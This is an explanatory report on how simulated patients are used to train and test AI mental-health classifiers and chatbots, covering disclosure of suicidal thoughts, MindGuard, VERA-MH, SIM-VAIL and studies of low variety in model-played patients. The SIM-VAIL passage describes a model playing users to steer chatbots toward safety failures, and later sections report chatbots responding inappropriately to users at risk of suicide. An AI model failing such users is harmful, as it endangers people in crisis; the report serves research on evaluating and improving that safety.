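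*Developing Simulated and Virtual Patients in Psychological Assessment* shows how a simulated history can become too coherent. The people playing the patients had trouble remembering details, and the participants interviewing them asked about things that were not in their profiles. The developers therefore let them invent the missing thoughts, feelings and behavior, starting from the character's main psychological mechanism. Details invented this way all stem from the same problem, whereas real patients also have worries, habits and aches unrelated to their diagnosis, which a clinician has to distinguish from symptoms.

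A long relationship is even harder to simulate. The script may describe a patient who has been seeing this therapist for a year, but the actor and the student have just met. Piot and colleagues accept that simulation may not capture what emerges in a long therapeutic relationship, although they think it can help clinicians practice particular moments, such as a breakdown in trust. Many chatbot users come back for months. The Ash user who invented a private code for suicidal thoughts had an earlier history with the chatbot, and the later messages made no sense without that history.

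### What suicidal people keep to themselves

*Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* (2023), a meta-analysis of 94 studies with just over a million participants, estimates that 45.9% of people who have had suicidal thoughts or shown suicidal behavior have told someone. Results vary so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find anything from 12% to 82%. In Healthed's *Most people thinking about suicide don't tell anyone*, one of the researchers says that only about 38% of people had told anyone about thoughts or behavior from the past month.

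Some of the disagreement comes from whom researchers ask and what period they ask about. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* found that 48% of adults with suicidal thoughts had told nobody. Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults*, surveyed 1,074 people who had ever had suicidal thoughts, and 75.6% had told someone. The first study covered only a month, and people have many more chances to tell someone over a lifetime. Brausch, Kalgren and Howd (2024), in *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors in a Clinical Sample*, found a similar disclosure rate, 75%, among 100 adolescent inpatients, but teenagers who tell nobody are also less likely to be admitted to hospital.

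The meta-analysis found that people disclosed less when speaking than when writing online, so chatbot users may type things they would not say aloud. But this finding doesn't show how many chatbot users have suicidal thoughts and never mention them. The clinicians who read 600 Ash conversations could count only the thoughts users expressed, so the true share of users with such thoughts may be well above the 1% they found.

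*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies that recorded whether people expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. Only 41% of those who died had expressed such thoughts when assessed. The figure was 46% for current and former psychiatric patients and 22% for everyone else.

Not all of the others were hiding suicidal thoughts. The studies that followed people over time did so for nine years on average, so someone who truthfully denied suicidal thoughts at the start may have developed them later. A study cited in *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* comes closer to measuring concealment. Of the adults in that study who had died by suicide, 27% had not talked about their suicidal thoughts with a confidant, and 8% had denied them when their physician asked.

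The 8% may look low because patients can only deny something if somebody asks. *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions* examined the records of Swedish patients who had died by suicide. During the patients' last two years, staff treating their physical illnesses noted signs of suicidality, including passing wishes to be dead, for only 24% of them. About a third had seen a doctor in specialised physical healthcare in their last month, and most had no assessment of suicide risk.

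There were also opportunities in Wales. According to *Contacts with primary and secondary healthcare before suicide*, one in three mental health patients who died by suicide had been in touch with primary care in the week before. More than a quarter had sought treatment for accidents, injuries or poisoning in their last year. The researchers suspect that some of these were self-harm that nobody had disclosed or recognized.

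Suicidal statements are also far more common than suicide. Hayward, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide*, found suicidal thoughts in 76.4% of emergency presentations to a psychiatric service, but only a very weak association between those thoughts and later suicide. In McHugh's follow-up studies, 1.7% of those who had expressed such thoughts later died by suicide. Anyone who makes a suicidal statement still needs care. But in a typical script, the patient is at risk and says so when asked, which ties disclosure to danger more closely than in real life.

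If the patient denied suicidal thoughts to every student, the answer would not help an examiner tell good students from bad ones. So the case writer gives the patient a secret and decides which question will get the patient to reveal it, as the Dutch researchers did in the case of the boy who had hit his head.

Outside an examination, a patient's answer to a question about suicidal thoughts also depends on who is asking and what has happened before. In *Non-disclosing youth*, young people who had told a mental health professional about their suicidal thoughts tended to have a better relationship with their most recent therapist. They were also more likely to have attempted suicide and to have told someone else before. The correlation with relationship quality was weak (about 0.25), and telling the professional may have improved the relationship. Still, people with the same thoughts can give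 opposite answers to the same question, and the same person's answer can change from one day to another.

A case writer can create a patient who denies everything, but it is hard to decide what else that patient should say. Someone who is hiding suicidal thoughts and someone who has none may send exactly the same messages. If the writer adds a clue so that the case can be solved, the clue reflects the writer's idea of how people hide things. Clinicians cannot easily supply better clues from experience, because they did not notice the patients who hid their thoughts successfully. A classifier's sensitivity on scripted disclosures therefore applies only to people who disclose their suicidal thoughts.

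### Which patients get a script

Someone has to choose which patients actors portray. Piot and colleagues note that educators often choose common psychiatric cases, especially for beginners, which can turn a statistical pattern into a stereotype, such as the patient with an eating disorder who is always a white middle-class woman. More advanced courses do include atypical patients, but only those that someone thought to include.

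The patients in Song's telemedicine scripts are also all fluent, while many real patients write in a second language, or badly, or in fragments. Translating a script or changing the patient's name and ethnicity solves only part of the problem, because groups can also differ in what they reveal. Black and Hispanic participants in the survey by Rodriguez and colleagues were less likely than white participants to have told anyone about their suicidal thoughts.

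Educators also leave out some cases and performers because the role could harm the person playing it. Piot and colleagues cite reports that some actors became exhausted and some had trouble separating the role from their own lives. The effects were stronger in adolescents who played depressed or suicidal patients. Casting people who have had the illness themselves might improve realism, but playing their own story could bring on a crisis, so a responsible educator would often hesitate to hire the performers most like the patients.

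*Developing Simulated and Virtual Patients in Psychological Assessment* used clinicians instead of actors, partly because actors can struggle to leave a role behind. MindGuard's developers also had psychologists play their patients. The role is probably safer for clinicians, but they have learned about mental illness mainly from people who sought help and talked about it. A language model can play a suicidal fifteen-year-old without putting a teenager at risk, but a developer who wants to compare its performance with a human's still has to decide whom to cast.

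### When repeatability and safety are good enough reasons

Educators can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that examinations must be fair and patients must be kept safe. Piot and colleagues add that a "good enough" portrayal is a better goal than a perfect one, since no single performance could represent everyone with a disorder. They propose a shared library of filmed portrayals, with several versions of each disorder, chosen by experts, including patients.

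There is also evidence that training with simulation works. A systematic review of simulation in psychiatric education covered 163 studies and pooled 27 of them, all randomized trials. Students and clinicians who trained with simulation had better attitudes, skills, knowledge and behavior immediately afterwards than the control groups. Three months later, the effects were large for behavior and small for skills and for benefits to patients. Only about a tenth of the studies had measured behavior or benefits to patients, so these later results are less certain.

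The reply holds when the purpose is to compare people on the same task or to prepare beginners for supervised work. A medical student who has practiced on a tidy case of depression later meets untidy ones on a ward, where a senior doctor can correct mistakes. Developers may release a safety classifier trained on tidy cases straight to the public. The need for safety explains why they use simulated patients, but it is no reason to think that simulated patients disclose, ramble or conceal as often as real people do.

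Bard and colleagues similarly suggest using role-play to find out what clinicians have learned to do, and recordings of real clients, perhaps every fifth one, to see what the clinicians do in practice.

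## How simulated conversations become training and test data

MindGuard is a good classifier to follow from start to finish because its developers at Sword Health published the models, the test set and examples of the instructions used to produce the training data. Their paper came out in February 2026.

### Writing the training conversations

Farinhas and colleagues began with about 300 scenarios, written by hand with advice from clinical experts. Each scenario belongs to one of MindGuard's three categories and to a narrower type, such as direct suicidal thoughts or metaphorical language. It gives the patient a background, a mood, a way of communicating and a course to follow, such as risk that builds gradually, stays ambiguous or recedes.

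GLM-4.6, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, played the patient in every scenario. Two of Sword Health's models took turns as the AI therapist, which never saw the scenario. The developers could run each scenario several times with different results, and they collected 5,812 patient messages.

One of the published scenarios concerns a lonely patient who lives alone and works from home. The instructions call for small talk and remarks about isolation in the first five messages. In the next two, the patient wonders whether anyone would notice if they disappeared. In the eighth, the patient says they want to die, and in the last five they make the plan more specific. The instructions label these stages "safe", "borderline" and "unsafe".

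Medical educators write scripts in which what the patient or caller discloses can depend on what they are asked. In the Dutch telephone study, the caller mentioned the boy's fall only if the call handler asked about a head injury. The lonely patient, however, is due to disclose in the eighth message whether or not the therapist has asked. Fixing the disclosure in advance is a sensible way to guarantee enough examples of risk. But if many of the scenarios work like this, the classifier's data will include few people who drop a hint, get a clumsy reply and change the subject.

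### One model as patient and judge

GLM-4.6 also labeled the data. The developers gave it each finished conversation five times, asked it to label every patient message, and kept the majority label. Of the messages, 62.1% were labeled safe, 21.3% self-harm and 16.5% harm to others. Many of the safe messages look risky, because the developers wanted the classifier to learn to distinguish such messages from those that show real risk. They include metaphors about death, accounts of past trauma, and passive suicidal thoughts in patients with strong protective factors.

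The judge could read the whole conversation before labeling any message, whereas a classifier in use has only the messages so far. Farinhas and colleagues chose this to get better labels, and it may well help the classifier pick up early hints. It could also produce labels that the messages up to that point don't justify. Suppose a patient mentions giving away a dog in the third message and describes a suicide plan in the sixth. Having read about the plan, the judge might label the third message as a warning sign, but the classifier has to learn that label from the first three messages alone. The judge is instructed to classify each message by its own content, which should limit the problem.

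Using GLM-4.6 both to write the messages and to label them is more worrying. If the model misrepresents how suicidal people write, the same error will affect both the messages and the labels. Collecting five answers for each label doesn't help, because they all come from the same model. No psychologist labeled the training messages, so nothing at this stage would reveal the error.

### A test set written by psychologists

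Psychologists wrote and labeled the test set. The ten who played patients chatted for 25 minutes at a time and sent at least ten messages per conversation. Farinhas and colleagues explain that this captures language that is hard to get from purely synthetic generation. That is a fair point, but it also implies that their synthetic training data probably lacks some of this language.

The psychologists played seven types of patient, including Nicholas, a 35-year-old electrician who states opinions as facts and avoids talking about his feelings. The developers designed these types with psychologists but used a language model to write the backstories, so even the human-acted conversations used as a reference were based partly on machine-written text.

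Three other psychologists labeled the messages by majority vote. The finished test set has 67 conversations containing 1,134 patient messages. About 42 of these messages (3.7%) are unsafe, split almost evenly between self-harm and harm to others, and they all come from 17 conversations.

The larger of the two MindGuard models scored 0.982 on AUROC, which measures how well a classifier ranks unsafe messages above safe ones. Two general-purpose classifiers scored slightly lower, with Meta's Llama Guard 3 at 0.970 and the largest version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard at 0.960. Their false positive rates differed more. With each classifier set to catch 90% of unsafe messages, MindGuard wrongly flagged 3.1% of the safe ones, Llama Guard 6.6% and gpt-oss-safeguard 8.4%.

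The best evidence that the simulated conversations were useful comes from comparing MindGuard with Qwen3Guard-Gen, the general-purpose classifier that the developers trained further to make it. On its stricter setting and at the same sensitivity as MindGuard, Qwen3Guard-Gen wrongly flagged 15.0% of safe messages, a larger share than MindGuard did. Some of the improvement probably comes from learning Sword Health's definitions of risk, which Qwen3Guard-Gen could not take into account. Still, MindGuard was trained on text that GLM-4.6 wrote and labeled, and it mostly agreed with psychologists about messages that other psychologists had written.

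The test is small, though. Catching 90% of the unsafe messages means catching about 38, and a 3.1% false positive rate means about 34 false alarms. The ratio of correct detections to false alarms depends on how common unsafe messages are. Only about 20 messages show a risk of self-harm, so catching or missing one changes the sensitivity for that category by about five percentage points.

A test on human writing is much better than a test on more of the same synthetic data. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes a small classifier that the Canadian AI institute Mila trained on synthetic text to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide. It scored 0.99 out of 1 on a measure combining sensitivity and positive predictive value when tested on 1,200 synthetic examples held back from training. Its sensitivity was about 0.89 on a smaller set of indirect and coded cases written by hand.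 These cases were meant to be difficult, so the drop is not due only to who wrote them. The developers say they still need to make sure the data works for real chatbot output.

Farinhas and colleagues also tested MindGuard as part of a chatbot, using simulated patients who began with everyday problems and introduced a crisis at a set point. With GLM-4.6 as the therapist, the smaller MindGuard model reduced the share of missed crises from 25.1% to 7.6%. GLM-4.6 also judged whether the therapist had missed a crisis.

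No real patients are involved at any stage. Farinhas and colleagues list as a limitation that MindGuard does not track a person's risk across sessions. They do not discuss how closely any of the patients resemble real ones.

### Simulated users that test chatbots

Other developers use simulated users to test how chatbots respond. The company Spring Health built VERA-MH to check whether a chatbot notices suicide risk and responds safely. SIM-VAIL, from researchers at University College London and elsewhere, covers a wider range of psychiatric problems. In both, one language model plays the user and another judges the chatbot.

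*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 personas. Clinicians decided that 30 should be at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. The developers assigned the other characteristics at random and independently of one another. These include social isolation, access to care and level of disclosure, which determines how openly the user talks about suicidal thoughts. Language models then added biographical details and sample phrases, and clinicians checked the results.

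Independent assignment gives the developers unusual combinations of characteristics that they might not have thought of, but it also removes the correlations between those characteristics. Unless the clinicians' check changed this, a high-risk persona is no more likely to be isolated than a low-risk one, and disclosure is unrelated to age or access to care. A chatbot's average score over the 100 personas therefore describes a population that doesn't exist, though it is still useful for comparing chatbots.

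*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) creates SIM-VAIL's 30 personas by combining five vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as reassurance or permission to do something risky. The personas have no settings for risk or disclosure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all 30 in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. It was instructed to stay in character while steering the chatbot toward a safety failure. Each conversation ended when Claude judged that it had succeeded, or after ten exchanges.

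*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Spring Health's clinicians checked an earlier version of VERA-MH.

| | VERA-MH | SIM-VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | 10 (now 100) | 30 |
| What clinicians rated | 90 whole conversations | 375 single exchanges |
| Raters | 6 psychologists and therapists from Spring Health | 27 doctors recruited online |
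| Agreement among raters | 0.77 (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.41 (correlation) |
| Agreement between judge and raters | 0.81 (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.49 (correlation) |
| Realism of the user, out of 5 | Median 4 for presentation, 3 for way of communicating | Average 4.15 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It can't be compared directly with a correlation, but SIM-VAIL's doctors clearly agreed with one another much less than VERA-MH's clinicians did. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that their judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinician, which is true but a low standard. The judge agreed better (0.73) with one of the study's own psychiatrists, who rated whole conversations and had helped write the user profiles.

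### Agreement is not realism

The agreement figures measure how closely the judge's ratings of the chatbot match the clinicians' ratings, so they can be high even if the simulated users are unrealistic. Bentley and colleagues provide some evidence for this, since their judge agreed with clinicians about equally well whether or not the clinicians had found the user realistic.

SIM-VAIL's realism ratings look better than VERA-MH's, but the raters had different tasks. SIM-VAIL's doctors read one message and one reply at a time, and rated whether they could imagine a real person sending that message to a chatbot. VERA-MH's clinicians read whole conversations, and some said the least realistic thing about the simulated users was that they tended to repeat themselves. SIM-VAIL's doctors could not have noticed this from a single message. VERA-MH's developers have since changed how the conversations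 are generated, which seems to have reduced the repetition.

The ratings also depended on which model played the user. VERA-MH's clinicians rated the users' way of communicating 3.21 on average when Gemini 3 played them and 2.52 when Claude Opus 4.1 did.

Neither group of raters had real users' messages to compare with. As with doctors trying to spot actors, a rating of 4 is hard to interpret without knowing what real messages would have received. It's also unclear how much the raters knew about what people type to chatbots. Only ten of SIM-VAIL's 27 doctors gave a specialty, and none of the ten was a psychiatrist. VERA-MH's raters were experienced therapists, but Belli and colleagues point out that therapists may be most familiar with talk therapy, while people are usually much more direct with chatbots. Belli and colleagues also doubt that anyone has settled what simulated conversations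 should be compared with, and they warn against drawing conclusions from their own realism ratings.

A more informative check is whether the simulated users followed their personas. Bentley and colleagues asked the clinicians to rate each user's suicide risk and disclosure from the conversation alone. Ratings of risk matched the persona 71.6% of the time, but ratings of disclosure matched only 36.5% of the time, close to the one third expected from guessing among three levels. Some of these mismatches may reflect differences between clinicians, and most were off by only one level. Even so, developers can't assume that the model will produce a user who discloses little when they ask for one. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the test where it matters most, since people who disclose little are the hardest to recognize as at risk.

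Weilnhammer and colleagues also say that their simulated users are "not empirically calibrated digital twins of real patients". They designed these users to stress-test chatbots, and they describe their results as a "risk floor", meaning that real conversations could go wrong in further ways. That description is reasonable for the kinds of failure they found, but not for how often failures happen, because most people who talk to a chatbot are not trying to make it fail.

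### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

The largest developers publish more about how they test their chatbots than about the data behind their classifiers. In December 2025, Anthropic described testing Claude on invented single messages, longer scenarios, and real conversations that users had shared through a feedback button. In the last test, Claude had to continue conversations in which an older model had sometimes responded badly.

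| Appropriate responses about suicide and self-harm | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Longer scenarios | 56% | 86% |
| Real conversations, continued partway through | 36% | 91% |

The two models performed almost the same on the invented single messages. On the real conversations, the older one responded appropriately about a third of the time and the newer one nearly always. The two tests differed in more than whether the messages were real. The real conversations were harder because Claude had to change direction partway through, and they came only from people who chose to send feedback. Still, a developer who relied on the single messages would not have known how much the older model needed to improve.

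These results concern Claude's replies, not the separate classifier that triggers the crisis banner on Claude.ai. In its protocol on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic says that its detection also covers users who want to help somebody else, and that "observed and anticipated real-world usage" informs its general approach. This suggests that real conversations play some part. Anthropic doesn't specify in either the protocol or the December post what data trained the classifier or what share of suicidal users it catches.

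Anthropic's newer documents are also mainly about the model's replies. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which reports the models' safety tests, Anthropic acknowledged that responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects, and reported that changes to Claude.ai's standing instructions largely fixed this. In August 2026 the company told Axios that it had invested in "expert-informed training" and in classifiers that recognize signs of crisis, but it gave no details of the data.

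OpenAI has moved toward simulated users. Before updating GPT-5 in October 2025, it worked with more than 170 mental health experts, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations found that the new version behaved as OpenAI wanted 92% of the time, up from 27% for the previous one. OpenAI cautioned that the error rates in its safety tests do not represent average traffic.

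By May 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) included a section called "Dynamic Mental Health Benchmarks with Adversarial User Simulations". The benchmark also appears in the GPT-5.6 system card and in OpenAI's August 2026 update, which introduced separate safety tests for users under 18. If its simulated users are adversarial in the same sense as SIM-VAIL's, the benchmark is better suited to finding failures than to estimating how often ordinary users encounter them.

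Transluce drew on patterns from real chats to simulate 50,000 conversations. It told Axios that it plans to release its evaluation tools by the end of 2026, which may let outsiders examine its simulated users more closely.

### When experts disagree about the label

Even perfectly realistic conversations would need labels, and clinicians do not always agree on them. In Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented user messages, scoring each from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm. They used the same written scale and had practiced together for 90 minutes, but their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually consider anything below 0.4 poor.

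The experts disagreed most about responses to hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, which are among the most dangerous cases, and least about responses to ADHD. The difference was modest: disagreement was about 0.14 of a point higher for suicidal thoughts than for ADHD on the five-point scale.

Interviews afterwards showed that much of the disagreement came from the psychiatrists' different principles. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Another thought a safe but cold reply was a failure, because the user might close the chat and not try again. The third wanted chatbots to remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Few responses did this, so this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2 for how clearly they stated the chatbot's limits.

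If one rater gives nearly every response the same score, the agreement figure will be close to zero whatever scores the others give, so a low figure does not always mean that the raters disagree about everything. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each of these views is. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that when the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, the answers on safety, empathy and correctness were split almost evenly. An informal poll is weak evidence, but it suggests that the disagreement was not peculiar to the original three.

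VERA-MH's clinicians agreed with each other far more than the three psychiatrists did, probably because the clinicians answered much narrower questions, such as whether the chatbot had given a crisis resource. They also worked for the same company and received feedback between rounds, which Bentley and colleagues acknowledge may have raised their agreement. Narrow questions help produce consistent labels, but someone must first decide what counts as a safe reply, which is what the psychiatrists disagreed about.

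Jafari and colleagues studied ratings of chatbots, so their figures do not apply directly to a classifier that labels users' messages. In MindGuard's test set, which is a closer comparison, three psychologists agreed unanimously on 94.4% of messages. However, high agreement is easy to reach when nearly all messages are safe, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.57. The psychologists disagreed on about 64 messages, more than the roughly 42 that were finally labelled unsafe. The classifier's score therefore depends substantially on how two of the three psychologists voted on the difficult cases.

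Taking labels from the persona, which specifies the user's level of risk, doesn't solve the problem well because the conversation may not show that risk. In 53 of 208 ratings in VERA-MH, clinicians saw less suicide risk in the conversation than the persona specified. In those cases, persona labels would have trained a classifier to find risk that clinicians could not see in the text.

Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping the experts' separate ratings instead of averaging them, and having a person review cases where the experts disagree. For a test set like MindGuard's, the developers could also report the classifier's score against each psychologist's ratings separately, which would show how much its performance depends on the vote.

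## Why simulated patients resemble one another

Simulated conversations can each be plausible and still be nearly identical to one another. *The Average Patient* (2026), from researchers at the University of Notre Dame and Simon Fraser University, measures how alike simulated patients are by comparing 17 language models with real people who filled in the same questionnaires. Most of its evidence therefore does not involve the actor.

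### Same total, different symptoms

The main questionnaire is the PHQ-9, which asks how often a person has had each of nine depression symptoms in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals run from 0 to 27. All three patients in this invented example score 15.

| Symptom | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure | 3 | 3 | 2 |
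| Low mood | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Sleep problems | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Tiredness | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Poor appetite or overeating | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Feeling bad about oneself | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Trouble concentrating | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Slowness or restlessness | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Patient A is exhausted and can't sleep or concentrate, but doesn't feel sad or worthless. Patient B feels sad and worthless and often thinks about death. Patient C has a little of each of these symptoms, as most simulated patients do.

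Real patients vary widely. *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* cites a study that found 1,030 different combinations of symptoms among 3,703 people diagnosed with depression. Only 1.8% of these patients had the most common combination.

The researchers compared simulated patients only with real people who had the same total score, because differences in severity would otherwise distort the comparison. Anyone who scores 27 has every symptom nearly every day, so very ill patients look alike whether they are real or simulated. When the totals match, any remaining difference is in which symptoms make up the score.

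Each model received a one-line persona, such as "a person living with moderately severe depression". It completed each questionnaire 50 times at each of four severities, then repeated this with a warning that questionnaires can detect exaggeration. The real PHQ-9 answers came from 41,714 adults in a US national health survey. Seven other questionnaires covered anxiety, general distress, physical symptoms, obsessive-compulsive symptoms, eating disorders and post-traumatic stress (two questionnaires).

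To measure variety, the researchers took pairs of people with the same total score and added up the differences between their answers. For patients A and B, this sum is 16. Among real people with PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, it averaged 7.35, but among patients played by the same model it averaged between 0.83 and 2.43. Across the questionnaires with enough data, real people varied more than simulated patients with the same totals, from 1.5 times as much on a short trauma questionnaire to 11 times as much for GPT-5.2 on the PHQ-9.

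The models rarely left out a symptom. At PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, they answered "not at all" 0 to 4.5% of the time, compared with 10 to 15% for real people. At least 99% of simulated patients had all of the first eight symptoms, while about half of real people with the same totals did.

The models also varied three to eight times less than 2,359 older adults in rural China who were entering a depression trial, so the difference does not seem to be only because most of the real people were members of the public rather than patients. The Chinese patients were even less likely than Americans with the same totals to report all nine symptoms.

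By contrast, simulated patients too rarely reported symptoms that are not typical of the named condition. On the questionnaire about physical symptoms, 21% of them reported fainting spells, compared with 76% of real people with the same total scores. Generating more patients in the same way would add many who are tired and sleepless but still too few who faint.

### The information budget

*The Average Patient* includes a formula that limits how much simulated patients can differ:

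H(X) ≤ I(persona; X) + Σ H(Xₖ | persona)

H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has 2. X is a completed questionnaire, and Xₖ is the answer to question k. The left side measures how much completed questionnaires vary across all the simulated patients. The first term on the right is how much information the persona provides about the answers. The second is the total randomness left in the individual answers once the persona is fixed, added up question by question.

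The proof splits the total variety in the answers into the information supplied by the persona and the randomness left in the questionnaire as a whole once the persona is fixed. That randomness can't exceed the sum of the randomness left in each answer, because answers that depend on one another make the whole questionnaire more predictable.

A persona that names only one of four severity levels can supply at most 2 bits of information. If the model always gave the same answers to the same persona, 10,000 simulated patients would produce at most four different sets of questionnaire answers. Any further variety has to come from randomness in the individual answers.

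Simulated patients vary little in how they answer the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire. Each question has four options, so its answers could have up to 2 bits of entropy, a measure of how varied they are. The models' answers averaged 0.29 to 0.73 bits, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 for real people with the same total scores. Over nine questions, this limits a model to the equivalent of 6 to 97 equally likely completed questionnaires for each persona, compared with roughly 1,300 to 12,500 for real people. These figures are approximate because they come from only 50 questionnaires per severity level.

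Longer personas allow more varied answers but don't guarantee them. The researchers also tried 400 client descriptions from CACTUS, an existing counseling simulator. Together, the descriptions can supply up to 8.6 bits of information, enough for every client to answer differently. But only 43 to 68% of the models' answer patterns were distinct, compared with 97 to 98% for real people, which means that much of the variation between clients was missing from their answers.

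### The average patient

The researchers propose that a model answers each question at the level typical of the named condition and severity. They call this the average-patient hypothesis. It predicts that simulated patients will vary little, have every typical symptom and reach a predictable total score. For example, if each of the nine answers departs from its typical level 5% of the time, at least 55% of the questionnaires for a given persona will be identical.

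Every question on the PHQ-9 concerns a core symptom of depression, so the hypothesis predicts that models will answer every question with 1 for mild depression, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe, giving totals of 9, 18 and 27. The models' median totals were 12, 17 and 25, so the prediction was close for moderate and severe depression but too low for mild. For the ten models whose answer probabilities were available, the predicted answer was the most likely one on 63 to 85% of questions.

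Giving every symptom the same score helps explain why simulated patients seem more ill than their labels. A PHQ-9 total of 10 to 14 conventionally indicates moderate depression, but a patient who scores 2 on each of the nine symptoms has a total of 18. The models may also have interpreted "mild depression" as a diagnosis, which usually requires a total of at least 10. To test this, the researchers gave two models a description of mild disruption to daily life, with no severity word. More than nine in ten responses still scored above the mild range.

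Detailed case histories don't necessarily make simulated patients less alike. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, had six models play five patients from published case reports, 50 times each. For 30% of the questions, the score was identical in all 50 runs. The models reproduced the most severe case fairly well but overstated the severity of the mildest by 1.4 to 2.7 points on a six-point scale. They varied how strictly the patients dieted but gave nearly all of them extreme worries about weight and body shape. Replacing the full history with a diagnosis and a few numbers made almost no difference.

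*The Average Patient* tests several ways of increasing variety with seven models. The table gives the median result for the PHQ-9. A result of 100% would match real people with the same total scores.

| What the model received | Variety compared with real people |
|---|---|
| One-line persona | 16% |
| The same, plus a name, age, job and source of stress | 23% |
| The same, plus a reminder that people differ | 29% |
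| A target total instead of a severity | 35% |
| Client descriptions from CACTUS | 39% |
| Detailed personas written with clinical psychologists | 41% |
| Five real people's completed questionnaires as examples | 48% |

No combination of model and instructions exceeded 57%. Larger models did not reliably produce more varied patients, and the full GPT-4.1 produced less varied patients than its two smaller versions did. Letting models reason before answering brought most totals into the requested range for three of the four models tested, but the patients still had nearly every symptom. Newer models now outperform all 17, so the exact percentages may be out of date.

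The study does not explain why the answers are so concentrated. One possible cause is post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites research in which models asked to draw a random answer from a range kept giving the same one, and did so more after each stage of post-training. The same models could describe the correct range when asked, so a model that can describe how patients differ may still play similar ones.

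Simulated patients may resemble one another partly because the people who rate answers for training tend to prefer typical ones, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes. Low variety is common, but the paper found that further training on suitable examples can correct it, as well as the excessive variety that some models produce.

The same pattern appears outside psychiatry. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models on a Lithuanian workplace survey and found that the simulated employees varied too little, were too consistent, and resembled one another even when different models played them. Using several models may therefore add less variety than a developer expects.

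### People told to fake an injury

Simulated patients may give flat answers because anybody who imitates a patient produces a stereotype, not because of anything particular to language models. *The Average Patient* tests this with data from an earlier study in which university students completed a questionnaire on 20 symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Of these students, 69 had suffered a psychological or physical injury, 46 were uninjured and answered honestly, and 39 were uninjured but were told to fake an injury to get a tuition discount.

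The students who faked an injury answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same totals. The margin of error runs from 75% to 103%, so there may have been no difference. When playing an injured student, each of the 17 models gave that answer at most 37% as often as injured students with the same totals. Another analysis, adjusted for the question and the total, found that the fakers used "not at all" somewhat less than injured students, but every model differed from the injured students much more.

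The models also faked injuries differently from the students. When told to fake an injury rather than play someone who really had one, 15 of the 17 models scored higher overall and gave a larger share of "extremely" answers. The students who faked did not score higher than the injured students.

The samples are small, especially at the high totals where the models scored, so the researchers could match each model's 60 responses to only 14 to 24 injured students, and used one student up to 18 times. Within the range of totals where most of the fakers scored, the models still answered "not at all" less than half as often as injured students. However, when the gap was measured in percentage points instead of as a ratio, only one model's gap was significantly larger than the fakers'.

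This measure distinguishes people from models, but it can't show whether the students were good actors. Uninjured students who answered honestly weren't imitating anyone, yet they used "not at all" 0.99 times as often as injured students with the same totals. People who fake an injury may answer like real patients because they still draw on their own lives, including which symptoms they don't have.

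These students were also untrained and wanted money. The psychologists who played MindGuard's patients wanted to portray someone accurately and worked from written descriptions, which might make their patients either more realistic or more typical. Still, the comparison shows that pretending does not always produce a flat set of symptoms, so at least some of the sameness comes from differences between a model and a person acting a part.

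### Simulating a whole population

In the studies described so far, the models were told what was wrong with the patient. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) gave four inexpensive models only a person's race, gender identity, income and relationship status, and asked for statistically likely answers. Each model answered 30 times for each of 120 combinations of these traits in each of two wordings, giving 28,800 responses in total. Keough compared them with the same US health survey, using the PHQ-8, which leaves out the question about death and self-harm.

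Scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points above the real average in every group that had a reliable one. Among cisgender personas, 18.2% reached the usual threshold for depression, compared with 7.5% of real adults. None of those 14,400 responses was in the severe range, although about one in 170 real adults scores there. More than half were between 5 and 9, compared with only 15% of real adults.

If a developer describes the simulated users without specifying how ill they are, the model could produce too many mildly distressed people and no severely depressed ones. *The Average Patient* found that specifying the severity does produce severe cases, but they all have much the same symptoms.

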